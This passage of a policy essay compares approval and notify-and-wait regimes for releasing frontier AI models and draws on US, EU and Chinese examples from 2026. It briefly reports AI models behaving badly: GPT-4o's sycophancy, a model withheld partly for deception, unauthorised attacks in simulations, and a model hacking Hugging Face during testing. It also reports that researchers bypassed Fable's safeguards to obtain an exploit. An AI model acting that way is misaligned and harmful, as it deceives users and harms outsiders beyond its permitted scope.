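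Limits are harder to write for a chatbot than for Fibresolve, which has one purpose and clear measures of accuracy. People use chatbots for everything from tax returns to grief, and no list of tests covers every use. The GPT-4o update would have met any plan that lacked a test for sycophancy. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the FDA's plans don't permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A plan for a chatbot should at least exclude a new base model, new training signals and new powers to act, such as access to users' bank accounts.

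### Consent at each stage

Developers already release some models in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with safeguards that route some risky questions to a weaker model, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

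A company could require the committee's consent before each wider stage of a release. If the committee didn't respond, the model would stay at its current stage, which is less disruptive than an ordinary hold because some users would already have it. The early stages also produce evidence about rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. It would almost certainly appear in a first stage with a million conversations, though someone would have to be looking for it.

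The evidence depends on who takes part and what the developer measures. Trusted organisations seldom try to misuse a model, so a first week without incidents is weak evidence about attackers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Astra's first stage had another purpose, which was to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. GPT-4o's small trial misled OpenAI because it measured whether people liked the answers. The committee should therefore decide before the first stage what the developer will measure and which results would stop the next stage. It should also cap the number of users at each stage, because the developer could otherwise describe a trial with ten million people as limited.

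### Approvals that expire

An approval could expire after a set time, so that the committee has to review the model again. A model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if users discover a way past its safeguards. Medical AI can also get worse gradually, and AEGIS notes that companies don't have to report a slow decline in accuracy to the FDA.

Letting the change plan expire, perhaps every six months, would be more useful than putting an expiry date on each version. Developers replace versions so quickly that expiry dates on them may achieve little. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT the following February. When the plan expired, the committee would compare the current model with the one it last reviewed in full and consider all the changes since then together. Part-time members could probably manage two such reviews a year, plus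 one for each new capability level.

If the committee misses the date for renewing the plan, withdrawing the model could harm hospitals or businesses that depend on it, but renewing automatically would let the plan continue without the committee's review. The company could instead keep the current version running and stop further updates, except urgent security fixes, until the committee acts. None of these options works for models that users can download.

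### Who decides what counts as small

| Design | Who classifies the change | How a risky change could get through | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or notice, depending on size | The developer, when it tests the model | The developer calls a large change small | Random checks, and any member can demand a full review |
| Limits approved in advance | The developer, using the committee's criteria | The criteria omit the relevant danger | An unexplained doubt takes the update outside the plan |
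| Staged release | Whoever defines the stages | An early stage is already a mass release | A cap on users at each stage |
| Expiring approval | The calendar | The change happens just after a renewal | A major change ends the approval early |

How a developer classifies updates can matter more than whether it calls its rule approval or veto. Suppose large updates need a full vote, while small ones go ahead after notice unless a distracted committee objects, with the same error rates as in the earlier five-member example. If the developer classifies every dangerous update as large, 5.8% of them reach users. If it classifies half of them as small, 54% of that half reach users and the overall share rises to about 30%, even though the company can still truthfully say that every major release needs approval.

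Version numbers should not decide how much review an update gets. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly because of deception, was numbered like a minor revision of a model released less than four weeks earlier. The product team should not classify its own updates either. Safety staff could do it and give written reasons. Any tester or committee member could move a change up to a fuller review, but only the committee could move it down. This would cause some unnecessary reviews. If there were too many, the committee could widen the list of permitted changes, which is safer than letting a busy product team reinterpret the list before a launch.

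Some changes, like OpenAI's accidental change to GPT-5.2's thinking time, never reach a classifier because nobody intended them. To catch those, the developer would have to regularly test the deployed model and compare the results with those of the version the committee approved.

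## Would either rule work for government review of AI models?

Either rule could work for models that run on their developer's own computers, if a law set the grounds for refusal, a deadline and a route to court. Neither would do much about models that people download from abroad, or about harm inside a company before a release. Review in the United States is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 two developers ended up waiting for approval. The European Union lets developers release a model and can restrict it afterwards. China's written rules describe a filing, though in practice companies need it before they open a chatbot to the public.

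### A review that nobody has to join

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director also helps set the threshold, with no outside check.

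On paper, this arrangement is weaker than notify-and-wait. The developer doesn't have to give notice, nobody has to approve or reject the release, and it can go ahead if officials don't respond. The order also bars its use to create a mandatory licence. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and a May draft had given the government up to 90 days.

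Officials showed the finished framework to a few companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. Various officials would share the work, so it is unclear whose objection would count.

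### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

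The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor.

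Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this was probably a wrongful hold, because the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government's action led to a stricter safeguard.

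The letter also reversed the default outcome. As Rozenshtein explains, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement at once by writing to a company, without public consultation. Until 12 June, the models could stay in use if the government did nothing, but afterwards foreign users could regain access only if it acted. The FDA's hold on a drug trial works the same way, except that the FDA has to tell the company what to fix, whereas Anthropic said the letter it received gave no specific details of the concern.

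### Why critics call it licensing

Next, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials were approving access customer by customer. In early July the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. His argument appears more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may launch. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers have reason to treat a government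 request as an order.

People with different politics have made similar complaints about this system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary preapproval regime on the day OpenAI limited its launch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made a similar complaint to Semafor. Still, the evidence is mainly two cases in one month. Unlike a normal licence, this system has no published criteria and gives the company no document it can rely on.

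It hasn't become more open since. In early November, the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a public-records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a chatbot user sees only answers, not the model's parameters or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release. It adds that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country. Just Security argues that mandatory preclearance would need an existing legal power or a new act of Congress. A developer that sued might therefore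 win, but it would have to keep its model switched off in the meantime.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires no approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the notice doesn't start a waiting period. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has a veto with no deadline, which it would mostly use after a launch.

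Before August the Commission had to negotiate access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Mythos had been causing concern since April, but the Commission did not confirm an access agreement with Anthropic until 1 June.

China's main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under rules from 2022. Those rules give providers ten working days after a service starts to file, and regulators 30 working days to register a complete filing. A draft of the Measures had required the assessment before a service opened to the public, but the final text dropped that condition.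 Article 23 deals with licences separately. Read literally, then, the filing is a notice rather than an application for approval.

In practice, China's registration system works as an approval. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after regulators cleared it. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers should submit their assessment when they file, and their models should meet pass marks, such as refusing at least 95% of a sample of questions they aren't supposed to answer. The regulator also publishes lists of registered services and tells providers to display their model's registration number in their apps, so an unregistered chatbot is easy to spot. A provider that must wait for a registration number needs approval, although the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says China's government has "veto power" over AI products.

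| Arrangement | If the government doesn't respond | What it can do after a release |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The release can go ahead | Use other powers, such as export controls |
| US export-control letter | Foreign users stay locked out | Grant a licence or lift the controls |
| EU AI Act | The release goes ahead | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or fine |
| China, on paper | The service may already be running | Order corrections or suspend the service |
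| China, in practice | The public service waits | The same |

### The case for a licence

The best argument for licensing is that a developer makes money from a launch while other people bear much of the risk. Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to leave decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra to a private company. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. He also expects companies that are behind their competitors to be more tempted to ignore such warnings.

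*Certified Safe* turns this argument into a procedure modelled on how the United States certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. In the application, the developer would estimate how the model's abilities would develop and describe the security around it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a card stating how the developer may deploy the model.

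This would settle what a complete file contains before anyone is in a hurry to launch. It would also have spared Anthropic's customers a sudden withdrawal, because the argument over safeguards would have happened before they depended on the model. The list would be hard to write because nobody yet knows which requirements would guarantee that a model is safe to release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and warns that a computing threshold could apply to many safe models.

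The executive order could make licensing easier to introduce later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's official benchmark is the groundwork a mandatory system would need.

### The case for notice and a power to stop

Supporters of notify-and-wait can reply that most models are safe enough to release and governments have few people who can examine them. If five developers launched models as often as Anthropic did between May and November 2026, officials who spent 30 days on each would have about eight reviews open at any time. A shortage of staff would delay every launch under licensing, while under notify-and-wait officials could concentrate on the two or three models that worried them and let the others launch.

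Delaying a release can also help foreign competitors. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default".

Several proposals that sound like licensing are closer to a veto, because they would give the government a power to block releases, and a model that officials never examined could still be released. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It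 cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this.

The law would need to limit the grounds for using the power. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government may switch off a model whenever someone reports one. But if officials had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would be as weak as the EPA was with new chemicals before 2016. A workable law could let them stop a release briefly when evidence is missing, but require evidence of serious harm for a longer stop.

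### Problems that both rules share

Any official who can stop a profitable product can use that power for other purposes. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration would demand concessions, including over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. Both worries are plausible. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the June letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls.

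An approval rule makes this kind of pressure easier to apply, because officials can hold a model back by doing nothing, without giving a reason a court could examine. A veto at least requires them to act, but that offers little protection if they can do so in a confidential letter. Either rule therefore needs published reasons and a quick hearing.

Review can also protect big companies from smaller ones, because a large developer can afford lawyers, extra tests and a month's delay. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the companies that have read the unpublished American rules are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor reported fears that firms without a briefing wouldn't volunteer for review. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, and reviewing only the most capable models would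 spare most small developers the cost.

Open and foreign models are harder to deal with. The American framework excludes open models, although developers can't take them back once they are released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, identifies release as the point at which control ends. The framework doesn't cover Chinese models either. One policy adviser told Axios that it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Anthropic said that an older Kimi model was among those that could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, so taking Fable offline didn't eliminate that ability. Foreign competition weakens the case for holding back a model that adds little to what people can already download, but it matters much less for a model well ahead of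 every open one.

Models can also cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and China's Measures don't cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use as one of the main obstacles to its proposal, which is partly why the proposal starts before training. A lighter remedy, which Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI supports, would require companies to report serious incidents and tell the government more about how they use models internally.

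### How well does the drug model fit?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as minimum standards for experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that it would suit advanced AI badly if simply copied, for reasons that can now be checked against the events of 2026.

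One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular compound at a particular dose, whereas Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The June dispute was about a filter, which Anthropic replaced in under three weeks. A licence for the model alone would not have covered that filter, and requiring a new licence for every filter change would have delayed the repair.

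Carpenter and Ezell also stress deep uncertainty about the harms. Researchers can use a drug trial to estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but nobody has a full list of the harms an advanced model might cause, let alone their probabilities. The events in June support their point. Sacks associated the bypass with a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic saw routine defensive work. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a scale that would score such bypasses on how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. Agreement on those scores would narrow disputes, though officials would still have to decide what score justifies a withdrawal.

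A third problem is that a model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. A drug trial limits how many people are exposed, but the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can harm outsiders even during testing. This is the most serious of the problems, because approval regulation relies on testing being safer than release.

Finally, many parties share responsibility for an AI product, including the developer, the cloud provider and the businesses that build on the model. In the case of the Amazon report, the fault came to light through a company that was both Anthropic's investor and its supplier. A regulator that dealt only with the applicant might never have heard of the fault.

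Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to make approval more practical. Government testers now examine models and safeguards before launch, which is some progress. But the American benchmark covers only cyber abilities and is classified, so outside researchers can't easily find its mistakes or improve it.

### If the government says yes and the committee says no

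A government licence would permit a release but not require it, just as FDA approval doesn't force a company to sell a drug. A safety committee's refusal would therefore still be legally valid after the government cleared a model. The refusal could become harder to defend inside the company, because executives could ask why five part-time members would know better than a national agency.

Clearance might also reduce the company's legal risk. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full FDA approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about its safety, although in 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device with only 510(k) clearance. If an AI licence gave similar protection, the committee could no longer cite the cost of being sued, which is one of its better arguments for caution.

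Members might also vote less carefully if they can rely on a regulator. In the earlier arithmetic, a careful five-member committee releases 5.8% of dangerous models. Adding a regulator that independently misses 20% of them would cut this to about 1.2%. But suppose the committee relies on the regulator and so also misses 20%, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 because both read the developer's tests. About 12% of dangerous models would then get through, about twice as many as with the careful committee alone.

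A government power to stop releases could instead make an internal refusal easier. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Sam Altman told customers that the government had asked for the limits, so nobody inside the company had to take the blame. A committee could warn executives that officials are likely to object, and that launching a model and then withdrawing it would hurt the company more than a delay. This works only if the government is known to use its power and its standards are predictable.

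The order of the two decisions also matters. A licensing law could require the committee to vote first and the developer to include that vote, with any dissents, in its application. The regulator would then learn about doubts that management might have left out, and the committee couldn't use the government's decision to avoid making its own. Under notify-and-wait, the notice could include the same record. The law should also state that the end of the waiting period is not a finding of safety. Otherwise executives could present the government's silence to the committee as approval, even if no official had read the notice.
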